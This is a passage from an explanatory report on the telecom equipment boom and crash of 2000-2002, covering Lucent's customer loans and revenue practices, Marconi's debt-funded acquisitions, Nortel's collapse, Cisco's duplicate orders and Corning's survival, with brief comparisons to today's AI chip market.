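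The Winstar software was one of at least ten deals in the SEC's complaint. (The SEC put its price at $125 million, $10 million less than the courts did.) Several others went through distributors, which buy equipment and resell it. Lucent had once recorded revenue from these sales only when the distributor found a customer, but from fiscal 1999 it recorded the revenue on delivery. The SEC alleged that two sales executives then promised distributors orally that Lucent would take back whatever they could not sell. One distributor, Anixter, took about $335 million of equipment over two years for resale to WorldCom. A switch built for one carrier is hard to sell to another, so without such a promise a distributor had little reason to take the risk.

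### How the loans distorted the forecast

Lucent financed some of its sales with loans to customers, so those sales overstated demand. Even when such loans fund only a small share of sales, they can make a forecast badly wrong.

Suppose an equipment maker's old customers spend a steady 900 a year. Newer carriers spend 100 in the first year and 200 in the second, all of it borrowed from the maker. Total sales rise from 1,000 to 1,100, or 10%. A planner who expects another 10% builds enough capacity for 1,210. If the maker then decides its loans are too risky and stops lending, sales fall to 900. The maker has a third more capacity than it needs and is owed 300 by customers who may not be able to pay.

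In the last quarter of fiscal 2000, Lucent's sales to telephone companies and internet providers rose 4.8% to $7.2 billion, an increase of about $330 million, according to CNNfn's *Lucent beats estimates* (2000). In the United States they rose 3.4%, but would have risen by about 21% without a drop in sales to one unnamed customer. Lucent credited strong sales to both new and established local carriers, according to Compound Semiconductor's *Lucent Technologies Reports Results for Fourth Fiscal Quarter* (2000). A manager could easily have concluded that demand was healthy and that one customer was the problem. But Lucent had lent money to some of the new carriers and was already setting more aside in case they failed to pay. Two months later it cut its revenue for the quarter by $679 million, about twice the growth it had reported in sales to telephone companies and internet providers.

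Lucent's new managers expected revenue to fall partly because the company would lend less to customers. InternetNews' *Lucent Makes $780 Million Correction* reports that Schacht attributed the expected fall to weak spending by carriers and "a more focused use of vendor financing".

Cash flow would have been a better guide. Lucent reported profits from its continuing businesses of $2.4 billion in fiscal 1999 and $1.4 billion in 2000. Its operations used $1.6 billion and $0.7 billion of cash in those years, mainly because customers were slow to pay and unsold equipment was piling up. By Redfield's figures, inventory grew by 34% in 2000 and sales by 11%. Lucent said in its accounts that it was making more to meet "current and anticipated sales commitments".

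Buying at the end of a quarter also made the forecast worse. If a customer takes in September what it would otherwise have bought the next spring, September's sales look strong and the next spring's fall short. The sales staff then need an even bigger deal to make up the shortfall. The bankruptcy court found that Winstar never needed some of the equipment it bought, so those purchases were no guide to future demand.

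Some of Lucent's staff knew this at the time. Winstar's executives had told Lucent's sales managers that Winstar was out of money, and the people who made oral promises to distributors knew that the equipment might be returned. The SEC alleged that they hid these promises from the finance staff, who saw only the revenue. UUNET's competitors had kept quiet about the traffic figures out of tact or self-interest, but Lucent's sales staff had quotas and bonuses that depended on high revenue.

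It is hard to tell how much of Lucent's growth came from its own lending, because loans that had been repaid or sold no longer appeared in its accounts. The loans certainly accounted for a small part of its sales, but probably a much larger part of its growth, since Lucent lent mostly to new carriers, whose purchases were growing fastest. The same question about growth applies to Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI and helps finance some of the companies that buy them.

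### Lenders' conditions and job cuts

Lucent's revenue fell 26% in fiscal 2001, from $28.9 billion to $21.3 billion, not counting businesses it had sold or was separating. It lost $14.2 billion on the businesses it kept, or about $16.2 billion in all. Much of the loss came from undoing past decisions. Lucent wrote off $3.7 billion for Chromatis, set aside $3.4 billion for job cuts, and paid $508 million to settle purchase commitments with its suppliers. When it separated its chip business, Agere, it had promised to buy at least $2.8 billion of Agere's products over three years from February 2001. It bought $325 million in the first eight months, about half the promised pace, and soon asked to change the terms.

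In February 2001 Lucent had to arrange emergency credit. *Lucent Secures $6.5 Billion in New Financing*, a news report from that month, describes a new $4.5 billion line and changes to an existing $2 billion line. Part of the new line went to Agere, which left Lucent with two lines of $2 billion each. The lenders took nearly all of Lucent's assets as security, including its Agere shares, and required minimum earnings and net worth each quarter. Lucent had itself set financial limits for Winstar the year before. Before a second round of cuts that summer, Lucent had to ask the lenders to relax their terms. They agreed in August, but the new terms delayed the full separation of Agere and restricted dividends. By then, ratings agencies had cut Lucent's debt to below investment grade, which shut it out of the cheap short-term borrowing it had relied on.

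Lucent announced 10,000 job cuts in January 2001 and up to 20,000 more in July. By September 2002 it had 79,000 fewer employees than two years earlier, a fall of 63%. Of those 79,000, about 28,000 left with businesses that Lucent sold or separated, and most of the others lost their jobs or took early retirement.

Lucent employed 5,600 people at its Merrimack Valley factory in Massachusetts in 1999 and 2000, and it was so short of skilled testers that it recruited from community colleges across New England. In June 2000 it made the factory its main centre for manufacturing optical equipment. More than 80% of those employees were gone within three years. Lucent sold the site for $13.9 million.

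Research spending held up longer than jobs did. It rose from $3.2 billion in fiscal 2000 to $3.5 billion in 2001, partly because Lucent had taken on the research of companies it had bought. Lucent told investors to expect a fall in 2002. When it separated Agere, it gave up the benefit of Bell Labs' research on chips and optical devices. Lazonick writes that by 2009 Bell Labs no longer did any fundamental research.

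The crash may not be the only reason Lucent gave up basic research. Lazonick also notes that IBM and Hewlett-Packard, which came through the same years successfully, were doing no basic research by then either. American technology companies were abandoning basic research anyway, though Lucent's losses probably made it do so sooner.

### Whether late products did more damage than lending

When Lucent warned investors in October 2000, it gave three equal causes, according to Computerworld's *Lucent shares hammered q4 profit warning* (2000): weak sales and margins in optical equipment, customers who might not repay, and falling sales of traditional telephone switches. The optical problem was OC-192, a product that sends 10 gigabits a second down a fibre. Carriers wanted it badly in 2000, and Lucent was late with it.

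Lazonick thinks Lucent had paid too much attention to AT&T, which had already laid fibre that could not carry the newest signals. Nortel had developed high-speed optical equipment earlier and took the market. Telecom companies in the United States raised their capital spending from $60.7 billion in 1999 to $85.4 billion in 2000, the industry's best year. Much of that spending went to optical networks, the fastest-growing part of the industry, where Lucent then had little to sell.

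The size of the losses also suggests that lending was not the main cause of Lucent's decline. Lucent set aside about $3.5 billion for bad debts in fiscal 2001 and 2002, compared with total losses of $26.8 billion over three years. About half of the fall in its American sales in 2001 came from its largest customers, established companies that did not depend on its credit. AT&T alone bought $1.7 billion less than the year before.

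Launching its OC-192 optical equipment on time would probably not have saved Lucent. Capital spending by American telecom companies fell to $36.4 billion in 2002, less than half the level of 2000. Lazonick points out that Nortel's lead in optical equipment only left it more exposed when that spending collapsed. Nortel had also lent heavily to its customers. An on-time launch would have improved Lucent's results in 2000 but left it with more optical factories to close in 2001.

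The two explanations are also compatible. According to Lazonick, Lucent's managers used acquisitions and risky loans to make up for products and customers they did not have. Because its products were late, Lucent could not sell as much as it had promised investors, and the loans covered the shortfall for a few quarters. The lending then made the crash worse by using up cash and credit just before Lucent needed them.

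Lucent never regained its former position. It sold new shares and convertible debt when its credit rating was too low for ordinary long-term bonds, and it sold or separated businesses to raise money, including the one that supplied networks to companies. Lazonick thinks these disposals deprived it of skills it needed once the market recovered. It did well with one standard for third-generation mobile networks, but failed to sell any equipment for the other, which dominated in Western Europe. In December 2006 it merged with Alcatel of France, which by then was almost twice its size.

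## Marconi and Nortel: established firms remade for the telecom boom

Britain's General Electric Company (GEC), unrelated to the American General Electric, made telephone exchanges, torpedoes, warships, fridges and petrol pumps. Between 1996 and 2001 it sold most of its businesses outside telecom, renamed itself Marconi and spent billions on American telecom suppliers, first from its cash reserve and then with borrowed money. Canada's Nortel was already a telecom company, but it reorganised itself around the internet and bought dozens of companies, mostly with its own shares. After orders collapsed in 2001, Marconi's creditors took over the company within two years, and Nortel went bankrupt in 2009.

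### The case against GEC's caution

Arnold Weinstock ran GEC for more than thirty years. He cut its headquarters staff from 2,000 to 100 and made his managers send him financial figures every month. GEC stayed profitable for three decades, through three deep recessions. By June 1995 it had £1.35 billion in cash, according to *Too cautious, my Lord* (Bowen, 1995).

Many investors thought this money was going to waste. GEC's shares had lagged the market since 1987. GEC had been about as big as Germany's Siemens in the late 1960s, but by 1993 Siemens had more than five times its sales. Bowen blamed Weinstock for pulling out of any business that looked too risky, and for relying on defence, where the government had long paid contractors their costs plus a profit. GEC replied that the comparison left out its joint ventures. It also pointed to Philips, which had kept making basic electrical components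 and "nearly went broke as a result".

Big shareholders were already complaining in 1991, and by 1996 The Spectator (1996) called GEC's cash pile "a reproach to it". Investment banks had their own reason to want a change, since they earn fees when companies buy and sell businesses. In *How the bankers killed Marconi*, Nixon (2001), who was one of the bankers, recalls working through the night on a presentation about how GEC's newly named chief executive might spend the money. The article is a polemic that blames the bankers for nearly everything, but this part of it is a first-hand account.

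The critics were probably right that GEC had missed out on growth. But Bowen complained that it had abandoned too many industries, which does little to support moving into just one. GEC's new managers spent its cash and also gave up its spread of businesses, though the first did not require the second.

### How the cash became debt

George Simpson, who had run the car maker Rover and the car-parts group Lucas, took over from Weinstock in September 1996. Nixon reports that Simpson sold the defence business to British Aerospace and the heavy engineering businesses soon after. He then tried to sell the telecom business too, and decided to expand it only when that failed.

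In 1999 GEC bought two American suppliers. Reltec made equipment for local telephone networks, and Fore Systems made equipment for data networks. Reltec cost about twice its yearly sales, a price that The Independent said "does not look exorbitant" by the standards of the time. The Independent's *On the up GEC* puts GEC's spending on telecom equipment makers that year at more than £5 billion. Simpson aimed to double the company's market value in five years, and investors liked the plan. The shares rose 23% in one week after GEC reported higher profits and strong telecom sales. By September 2000 the company, now called Marconi, was worth £35 billion, according to *Lord Simpson* (Chaundy, 2001).

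In 1995 Marconi held £1.35 billion of cash. By the end of March 2001 it had net debt (borrowings minus cash) of £3.2 billion, a swing of about £4.5 billion. That is a little less than it spent on telecom companies in 1999, though the match is only rough because other deals also brought money in and took it out.

John Mayo, the finance director, later wrote that by February 2000 it was obvious to him that telecom shares were absurdly overvalued. He concluded that Marconi should sell itself, but the other directors disagreed. The economist John Kay thought the idea absurd. Kay (2002) points out in *A vital item is missing* that a fund manager can sell an overpriced share, but a business depends on the loyalty of its customers and staff.

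Marconi had the less drastic option of selling new shares. At its September 2000 value, an issue worth a tenth of the company would have raised £3.5 billion, enough to clear the net debt it had six months later. The announcement would have lowered the share price somewhat, but the company would have entered the crash owing very little.

### Seven weeks in 2001

On 17 May 2001 Marconi announced that its sales had risen 21% in the year to March and its operating profit 8%, to £807 million. It warned that the next six months were unlikely to show any improvement, but expected growth over the full year. It thought the market would recover around December, led by Europe's established carriers, because it saw no "significant over-capacity in Europe". Before Marconi's announcement, Lucent had announced 10,000 job cuts and Nortel had cut its forecast twice.

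The UK's financial regulator later investigated what Marconi's managers knew and when. The table uses figures from the Financial Services Authority's *Final Notice* (2003).

| Forecast for the year to March 2002 (£ million) | Sales | Operating profit, first half | Operating profit, full year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 May, public | Not given | About 320 | More than 807 |
| 26 June, internal | 7,435 | −47 | 491 |
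| 30 June, internal | 6,364 | −121 | 272 |
| 2 July, internal | 6,200 | 0 | 400 |

On 12 June Simpson told the outside directors that revenue in the first two months had been 10% lower than a year earlier. The full accounts for those months showed an operating loss of £180 million, compared with £24 million the year before. When the divisions sent in new forecasts on 26 June, the senior managers rejected them because the costs looked wrong, and the regulator accepts that the costs were wrong. The managers expected the corrected forecasts to show a higher profit, but over four days the divisions cut their sales forecast by more than £1 billion. Market research that Marconi had commissioned from outsiders still predicted that sales would grow by 6% to 12%.

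The final forecast had sales falling by 11% and profit by half, because costs were expected to fall by only about 5%.

On the morning of 4 July, Marconi announced that it was selling its medical equipment business to Philips, and trading in its shares was halted. That evening it warned that it would only break even in the first half and that profit for the year would be about half the previous year's. The shares closed the next day at 112.5 pence, down 54%.

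The regulator faulted only the timing of Marconi's warning. It found that Simpson and the chief financial officer had accepted the new figures by 2 p.m. on 2 July, so Marconi should have told investors by the evening of 3 July, about a day before it did. The regulator did not allege bad faith, and its only sanction was to publish the finding. It did not rule on whether the May forecast had been reasonable, which mattered far more to anyone who had bought shares because of it.

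The July forecast was also too high. On 4 September Marconi disclosed an operating loss of £227 million for April to June and expected a loss for the half year. It set aside another £500 million for stock it might not sell and £150 million for customers who might not pay. According to its statement in Light Reading (2001), it also expected to write off £3.0 billion to £3.5 billion of goodwill, the amount it had paid for companies beyond the value of their identifiable assets. By then Simpson, Mayo and the chairman had lost their jobs.

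### The creditors take over

Marconi lost £5.1 billion before tax on sales of £2.6 billion in the six months to September 2001. Its net debt rose by more than £1 billion over the same months, to £4.3 billion, according to The Register's *Marconi loses £5bn* (2001). In October it began talks with its banks and bondholders.

The result was a debt-for-equity swap, in which lenders cancel what a company owes them and become its owners. Lightwave's *Marconi unveils GBP4bn debt-for-equity restructuring* gives the terms. The banks, owed £2.2 billion, and the bondholders, owed £1.8 billion, together received 99.5% of the shares in a new company. Existing shareholders kept 0.5%, plus the right to buy another 5% if the company recovered enough. The High Court approved the plan on 12 May 2003, and it took effect a week later.

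Weinstock never commented publicly on Marconi's troubles, but The Herald's *Lord Weinstock, great industrialist who led GEC successfully until his retirement* reports that he was privately critical of Simpson's strategy.

### Nortel buys its way into the internet

Nortel made its name by moving early from analogue to digital telephone switches, but it came late to the internet. *Report cites culture of arrogance* (Henderson, 2014) quotes Peter Chapman, a senior manager in Nortel's technology office, who thinks the company should have begun developing products as soon as it saw that the internet would be huge. It did not, he said, "and then they needed it in a hurry". John Roth, who became chief executive in 1997, called his plan to move Nortel from telephone technology to the internet the "Right Angle Turn".

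Between 1997 and 2001 Nortel bought several dozen companies for about $32 billion, mainly in shares, according to Research Money's *Nortel doomed by tech blind spots, buying binge and failure to listen*. It bought some of them partly to keep them away from Cisco, its main rival in internet equipment. The effect shows in Nortel's annual report for 2001. During 2000 shareholders' equity rose from $13.1 billion to $29.1 billion despite a loss that year, while long-term debt rose only from $1.4 billion to $1.6 billion.

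Investors rewarded the plan. Nortel's market value rose from $23 billion in 1997 to $250 billion in 2000, according to *Towards an environmental awareness model integrating formal and informal mechanisms* (Calof, Mirabeau and Richards, 2015). Customers were generally pleased with the plan too. Lawrence Surtees, an analyst at the research firm IDC Canada, told IT World Canada in *Telecom equipment giants rethink the value of vendor financing model* that an executive who held back would have had to answer to a board that pointed to competitors, and would have seen the company's shares fall.

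### A forecast that lasted four weeks

Nortel's revenue grew 42% in 2000, and its sales of long-distance optical equipment more than doubled. On 18 January 2001 it forecast that revenue would grow 30% that year, to about $39.4 billion, according to CNNMoney's *Nortel meets 4Q target* (2001). On 15 February it cut that forecast sharply and projected a first-quarter loss. On 27 March it lowered its first-quarter forecast again. Revenue for the quarter was $6.18 billion, slightly less than a year earlier, and Nortel added 5,000 job cuts to those already planned.

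Nortel's 2001 revenue was $17.5 billion, or about $18.5 billion including the businesses it was closing. That was less than half of the January forecast. Sales of long-distance optical equipment fell 71%.

The SEC later alleged that by mid-October 2000 Nortel's managers expected that year's revenue to fall almost $2 billion short of internal projections, and that a similar shortfall looked likely for the first half of 2001. Companies often set internal targets higher than their public ones, and Nortel did meet analysts' expectations for the end of 2000, so missing the internal target need not have meant missing the public one. Still, a shortfall of that size is hard to reconcile with a forecast of 30% growth. Shareholders filed more than 25 lawsuits over the guidance.

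Nortel had also been adding capacity. It spent $1.3 billion on plant and equipment in 2001, mostly in the first half, because of commitments it had made in late 2000. It did not cancel a plan to expand its optical factories until the second quarter. It had agreed on supply terms with contract manufacturers before the downturn, and warned that it might have to compensate them if it could not meet those terms.

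In June, Roth told investors to expect a $19.2 billion loss for the quarter and blamed carriers that had cut orders after losing funding, according to Tech Monitor's *Nortel announces expected loss*.

### Credit that disappeared with the customers

Like Lucent, Nortel lent money to its customers. Its credit commitments fell from $4.1 billion at the end of 2000 to $2.8 billion three months later, according to figures from Roth in eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires* (2001). The $4.1 billion covers only money that Nortel had promised and customers had not yet borrowed. Some accounts give $5.2 billion, which also includes the loans customers had already taken.

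Much of the $1.3 billion fall in commitments over three months probably came from customers in trouble rather than from Nortel choosing to reduce its risk. During 2001, several customers failed to meet the conditions for borrowing or reduced their orders, and Nortel cut or withdrew their credit. Each cancelled loan probably also meant a lost sale. By December the commitments were down to $1.6 billion.

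Nortel had much less success with the money it had already lent. Customers owed it about $1.5 billion at the end of 2000 and $1.4 billion a year later, before allowances. Nortel raised its allowance for losses from 29% of the total to 66%, close to the 70% that Lucent set aside. During the boom Nortel passed many of its loans on to other lenders, but in 2001 those lenders became much less willing to take them. One borrower, the carrier NETtel, received $150 million of credit from Nortel in 2000 and filed for bankruptcy that October. The highest bid for its assets was $21.4 million.

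### Cash and debt against shares

An invented example shows why it matters how a firm pays for its acquisitions. A firm worth 100, with no debt, buys another for 50. Then the value of both businesses falls by 80%, so together they are worth 30.

- **If the firm borrowed the 50**, it owes 20 more than it is worth, and its lenders can take it over.
- **If it paid in new shares**, it owes nothing. The original shareholders own two-thirds of the firm, worth 20, and the people who sold the other business own the rest, worth 10.

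A bad acquisition is equally bad whether the firm pays with borrowed money or with shares. With shares, however, the sellers bear part of the loss, and no lender can force the firm to close. Marconi in March 2001 was close to the first case, with net debt of about 46% of a year's sales. Nortel was close to the second, with long-term debt of about 6% of a year's sales at the end of 2000 and about as much in cash.

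Nortel's losses were far larger than Marconi's. In 2001 it lost $27.3 billion, including $12.4 billion written off the value of companies it had bought. But a write-off uses no cash, and Nortel's operations brought in $425 million that year, partly because it collected old customer bills and ran down its inventory. It could also still borrow, selling $1.5 billion of notes on 8 February, a week before its first warning, and another $1.8 billion in August. Marconi's write-offs used no cash either, but it had already spent the money in 1999 and still owed much of it.

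The sellers who accepted Nortel's shares did badly. JDS Uniphase, which made optical parts, sold some of its assets to Nortel for shares in early 2001. People who bought JDS Uniphase's own shares between Nortel's January forecast and its February warning sued Nortel over the deal.

Kay noticed something similar at Vodafone, the mobile phone company, which spent €250 billion on foreign acquisitions and was later worth half that. Kay (2003), in *Vodafone triumphs, Britain picks up the bill*, argues that Vodafone's former boss kept his reputation while other telecom bosses lost theirs because he had paid in shares. That is a good reason for a firm to pay with shares when they are overpriced, but paying in shares also makes it easier to overpay, because the cost is spread over all the shareholders and the firm never has to pay in cash.

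### Why Nortel failed eight years later

Nortel survived the crash, but much weaker. During 2001 its debt rose from 6% to 47% of its total funding (debt plus shareholders' equity). Its workforce shrank from 94,500 at the start of that year to about 35,000 by the end of 2003. On 14 January 2009 it filed for bankruptcy protection, a day before it was due to pay $107 million in interest, according to OBJ's *‘Nortel did not need to die’* (2019). It then sold all its businesses.

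Jonathan Calof, a management professor at the University of Ottawa, led a three-year study of Nortel's failure. His team surveyed 343 people and interviewed 133, including almost half of the officers who had worked at Nortel since 1997, as well as customers and competitors. The University of Ottawa's *Key lessons learned from the demise of Nortel* (2014) names three broad causes: a harsher market, customers who no longer believed Nortel would survive, and a company too weak to adapt.

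The team traces part of that weakness to the boom. To speed up decisions, Nortel under Roth split its central research laboratory, Bell-Northern Research, among four product divisions, which focused mostly on the next few years. It also closed a centre where telephone users tried out new equipment, cut back the staff who tracked competitors, and dropped some of the forms that managers had used to approve sales. Dozens of acquisitions then left it with incompatible accounting systems. Some people told Calof and colleagues that it took several months after a quarter ended to find out the real figures. A company in that position would struggle to notice falling demand.

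John Tyson, who had headed advanced technology at Nortel, told Henderson that the company used to reserve 15% of its research budget for long-term work that no executive could touch. The study found that in later years Nortel spent 55% of its research money on products near the end of their life and only 8.5% on future and emerging ones.

From 2002, customers read Nortel's accounts and worried that it would not be around to maintain their equipment. The Ottawa team calls this doubt the "black cloud". Nortel's managers did little to dispel it because they were dealing with corrections to past accounts. The SEC alleged that executives had adjusted earnings to make Nortel look profitable again and to pay bonuses. The board fired the chief executive, Frank Dunn, in 2004. By 2008 Nortel was losing new wireless business from Vodafone, Verizon and other large carriers because of this doubt.

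Nortel could still badly misread demand in 2006 or 2007, when an internal document cited large recent sales to two key customers as evidence that a turnaround was well in hand. Those customers later told the researchers that they had been stockpiling Nortel parts in case the company went out of business.

Most of this evidence comes from people looking back on a famous failure, and engineers who lost their laboratory have a reason to blame the managers who broke it up. The researchers also warn that one company is weak evidence for general conclusions. Still, the customers, who had less reason to defend the laboratory, agreed with the engineers that Nortel had stopped responding to customers' needs.

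Calof thinks the bankruptcy was avoidable. Customers wanted Nortel to merge with another company, or to sell some of its four main businesses and concentrate on one or two. Henderson says the team thinks selling businesses may have been the only way to save Nortel from 2006 onwards. Some of what it owned was still worth a lot, since buyers paid $4.5 billion for its patents after the bankruptcy.

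## Cisco and Corning: suppliers that survived the crash

Cisco sold about 80% of the world's routers, the machines that direct data across the internet, and Corning made more optical fibre than any other company. Both misjudged demand about as badly as Marconi and Nortel did. Cisco's sales fell 30% in one quarter of 2001, and Corning's telecom sales fell 63% in 2002. Both survived as independent companies, mainly because they had plenty of cash when orders stopped. Corning also made other products that were still selling.

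### How double orders misled Cisco

Business magazines admired Cisco's ordering system. Outside contractors made most of Cisco's equipment, and its software gave managers current figures on orders and stock, so the company hoped to hold almost no inventory. It tried to balance its books every night, according to eWeek's *Cisco Limping From Sudden Shortfall* (2001). The system counted orders accurately but did not show which ones customers meant to keep.

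A shortage can fill an order book with purchases that nobody intends to make:

1. **Parts run short.** Cisco expected customers to stop buying in late 1999 because they feared the Y2K software bug. Demand grew instead, and in early 2000 memory chips and optical parts ran short.
2. **Customers order twice.** A customer who can't wait orders the same router from two distributors and plans to keep whichever arrives first.
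3. **The supplier counts both orders.** By October 2000 Cisco had $3.8 billion of unfilled orders, according to strategy+business' *Why Cisco Fell*. It was telling customers late that year to expect delivery in 26 weeks, and a longer wait gives more customers a reason to order twice.
4. **The supplier reserves parts.** Cisco stockpiled components with long lead times and promised its contract manufacturers that it would buy more.
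5. **The orders vanish.** Once a customer's router arrives, it cancels the other order. The supplier still has the parts.

Suppose customers want 100 routers a month and the maker can build only 80. After five months it owes customers 100 routers. If half of the waiting customers have ordered twice, it records orders for 150. It plans to clear the queue over the next five months, so it commits to parts for 650 routers, 500 for new orders and 150 for old ones. Customers need only 600, so parts for 50 routers are left over. If demand also falls to 60 a month, customers need only 400, and parts for 250 are left over.

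Business school professors Mor Armony and Erica Plambeck studied duplicate orders after reading about Cisco. *The Impact of Duplicate Orders on Demand Estimation and Capacity Investment* models a manufacturer that sells through two distributors. The manufacturer overestimates demand because it counts some customers twice. It also treats each cancelled duplicate as a lost sale, so it concludes that customers are less patient than they are. To avoid losing customers who won't wait, it builds extra capacity. In one of the paper's examples, it ends up with 20% too much.

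Plambeck called the model "not very realistic" because a real supplier has many distributors and customers place duplicate orders more often as delays grow. But she thought Cisco would have lost much less if its managers had spotted the duplicates, according to MHL News' *Invisible Duplicate Orders Impact Sales Forecasts*. She also said that Intel and other chip companies ignored their order books when estimating demand because they could not separate real orders from duplicates. Buyers of scarce AI chips have the same reason to place duplicate orders.

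It is hard to tell how many of Cisco's orders were duplicates. Ian Bell, a former manager, recalled customers "double- and triple-ordering products just so they could get them on time" in the Los Angeles Times' *Cisco’s Slump Kills Off Some High-Tech Myths* (2001), but he had left Cisco in 1999, before the worst shortages.

Duplicate orders seem to have been only part of the problem. Customers were also buying less. Cancelled orders never count as sales, yet Cisco's sales fell from $6.7 billion in the quarter ending January 2001 to $4.7 billion in the next. Some large carriers had cut their spending in December 2000, and smaller ones were going bankrupt.

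Cisco's orders swung much more than its sales. Cisco (2001) reported that orders were more than 70% above the previous year's level in November and 30% below it a few months later. Sales were about 60% higher than a year earlier in the half-year to January, then 4% lower in the next quarter. Duplicate orders would produce this pattern, because they inflate orders during a shortage and disappear afterwards. However, orders usually move before sales, so some of the gap would have appeared without any double ordering.

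### What the $2.25 billion charge paid for

On 16 April 2001 Cisco (2001) announced 8,500 job cuts, including 2,500 temporary and contract workers, and estimated that it had about $2.5 billion of excess inventory. The final charge for that inventory, three weeks later, was $2.25 billion and pushed Cisco to a $2.7 billion loss for the quarter. Larry Carter, the chief financial officer, said demand had exceeded Cisco's expectations for most of 2000, so the company had kept adding inventory and capacity.

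The charge covered goods Cisco had agreed to buy as well as goods it already had. Its annual report to the SEC shows what happened to the first $572 million by the end of July:

| Use of the money set aside | Amount ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Settling promises to buy from suppliers | 329 |
| Scrapping parts | 105 |
| Selling parts | 89 |
| Using parts after all | 49 |

Cisco had set aside $329 million for those promises but settled them for about $200 million. Its suppliers accepted about 61 cents on the dollar from a customer that could easily have paid in full.

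Cisco owned few factories and had expected outsourcing to let it cut production quickly, but it could not simply cancel its commitments to manufacturers and had to pay for unused capacity. Leftover parts were also hard to sell. Some, such as memory chips, had other uses, but most of the value was in specialised chips and assembled equipment that would be out of date before customers started buying again. Meanwhile, failed internet companies were selling barely used Cisco equipment on eBay.

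Nortel, Lucent, Corning and JDS Uniphase also announced large write-downs of unsold goods in the first half of 2001, according to the magazine CFO.

### Why Cisco could afford the mistake

At the end of July 2001 Cisco had $18.5 billion of cash and investments, though it had pledged about $1.3 billion of that as security for leases. Newspapers often reported about $4 billion, which left out most of the investments. The inventory charge was about an eighth of the $18.5 billion. Cisco also had a $500 million credit line that it had never used, and its balance sheet showed no long-term debt.

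Cisco had bought 71 companies since 1993, and like Nortel it issued large numbers of new shares to pay for them. Many of the purchases were poor. For example, it paid $500 million for Monterey Networks and then cancelled Monterey's main product. But Cisco did not have to repay anyone for these purchases. Its operations brought in $6.4 billion of cash in fiscal 2001, a year in which it reported a loss of $1.0 billion.

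Cisco had lent money to customers too, but much less than Lucent had. By May 2001 customers owed it $800 million, and it had set aside $700 million in case they did not pay. Ammar Hanafi, Cisco's vice president of business development, told eWeek that customers had compared suppliers partly on the financing each offered. Shareholders alleged in a lawsuit that some loans exceeded twice the price of the equipment. Cisco called the suit groundless, and its head of financing said lending more than the purchase price was typical in the industry.

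A year after its record loss, Cisco (2002) reported a quarterly profit of $729 million. Its sales had risen only 2%, to $4.8 billion, and were still far below the $6.7 billion of early 2001. Cisco returned to profit because it had cut costs and took no new inventory charge. When the chief executive, John Chambers, announced the job cuts, he still expected long-term growth of 30% to 50% a year. A year later that forecast looked badly wrong, but Cisco had cut its spending enough to make a profit on lower sales.

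### Corning's expansion

In 1970 Corning, a glassmaker founded in 1851, invented the first glass fibre useful for long-distance communication. In the 1990s the company put Wendell Weeks, then a vice president, in charge of a new optical fibre business to supply the growing internet. By 2000 investors valued Corning at nearly $100 billion, according to *A Meta deal just turned this 175-year-old company into a linchpin* (Goldman, 2026).

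The table uses figures from Corning's *2002 Form 10-K* (2003), which leave out a lens business that it sold in 2002.

| Year | Sales ($ billion) | Capital spending ($ billion) | Long-term debt ($ billion) | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 3.7 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 18,200 |
| 1999 | 4.6 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 20,400 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 40,400 |
| 2001 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 4.5 | 30,300 |
| 2002 | 3.2 | 0.4 | 4.0 | 23,200 |

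Corning's spending on factories peaked in 2001, when its sales were already falling. Like Nortel, it was still paying for projects it had approved during the boom. It later abandoned some of them, including a new fibre plant in Oklahoma City.

It also bought companies at the top of the market. In December 2000 it acquired an optical components business from the Italian firm Pirelli and Cisco. Six months later it wrote off $3.0 billion of what it had paid. By then, major customers had cut their forecasts and cancelled orders, according to Corning's *2001 Form 10-K* (2002).

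The market for fibre itself then collapsed. Corning estimated that the world bought about half as much fibre in 2002 as in 2001, and that North American demand fell by about 65%, according to Converge Digest. Corning's shares, which had traded as high as $70.25 in early 2001, fell as low as $1.10 in the last quarter of 2002.

### How Corning stayed solvent

Corning raised money before it needed it. In November 2000 it sold 30 million new shares and $2.7 billion of bonds that paid no regular interest and were not due until 2015. Marconi, which could have done the same, entered the crash deep in debt. Investors who bought Corning's shares and bonds did badly, and some sued, alleging that the company had misled them.

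Corning then cut its spending quickly. It stopped paying dividends in July 2001 and suspended its telecom expansion indefinitely that autumn. In 2001 it approved plans to close seven major factories and cut about 12,000 jobs, followed by another 7,100 job cuts in 2002. Capital spending fell by $1.4 billion between 2001 and 2002, more than the cash Corning raised in 2002 by selling a business and new shares.

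Corning ended 2001 with $2.2 billion in cash and $2 billion of unused credit lines. A year later, after its sales had almost halved, it still had $2.1 billion in cash and short-term investments and had not touched its $2 billion credit line. It kept its cash steady partly by raising about $1.2 billion in 2002:

- It sold its precision lens business, which made parts for projection televisions, to 3M for about $800 million in cash, with up to $50 million more to come. The business was healthy and had earned $100 million before tax that year.
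- It sold preferred shares, which would later convert into ordinary ones, for $440 million.

Corning spent about $800 million on reducing its debts. By then investors doubted that it would repay its bonds and were willing to sell them cheaply. It bought back $493 million of bonds for $308 million, or 62 cents on the dollar.

Corning's other products also helped a great deal. The half of the company that made glass for flat screens, parts for catalytic converters and laboratory equipment lost only 4% of its sales in 2002. GEC had owned a similar mix of unrelated businesses before it sold most of them to become Marconi.

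Corning was still in some danger. Ratings agencies cut its debt to below investment grade in July 2002. To use its credit line, it had to keep debt below 60% of total funding, and at the end of 2002 debt was at 47%. By a rough calculation, another $1.9 billion of losses would have taken it over the limit. It had lost $1.3 billion in 2002 and $5.5 billion in 2001.

### Why Corning kept making fibre

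Corning closed its fibre plants in Australia and Germany for good but only mothballed its large plant in Concord, North Carolina. It believed it could restart the plant within six to nine months, much less time than building a new one would take. It also bought a controlling stake in a Chinese fibre maker from Lucent.

Corning expected demand to return because bandwidth use was still growing. It thought that carrier mergers, changes in public policy and profitable broadband services would eventually bring back orders. It also had more experience making fibre than its competitors and believed it had lower costs than several of them. It was less committed to the components business it had bought during the boom, and by early 2003 it was considering other options for it.

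At the start of 2002 Corning expected the telecom industry to recover late that year or early in 2003, but by the end of the year it had pushed the date back to 2005. "We were just off by a decade or two," Weeks, now the chief executive, told Fortune (2024) about the company's belief that the world would need far more fibre.

Keeping the fibre business now looks like a good decision, but shareholders who bought at the peak had to wait a very long time. In December 2024 Corning was worth $41 billion, less than half its value in 2000. The company could wait because its other products supported it. A firm that made only fibre might have been just as right about the long run and still gone bankrupt.

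The crash also left Corning cautious about debt. At the end of 2008, in the middle of a financial crisis, it had $2.8 billion in cash and $1.6 billion of debt, of which less than $250 million was due in the next four years.

### Customers who help pay for the factories

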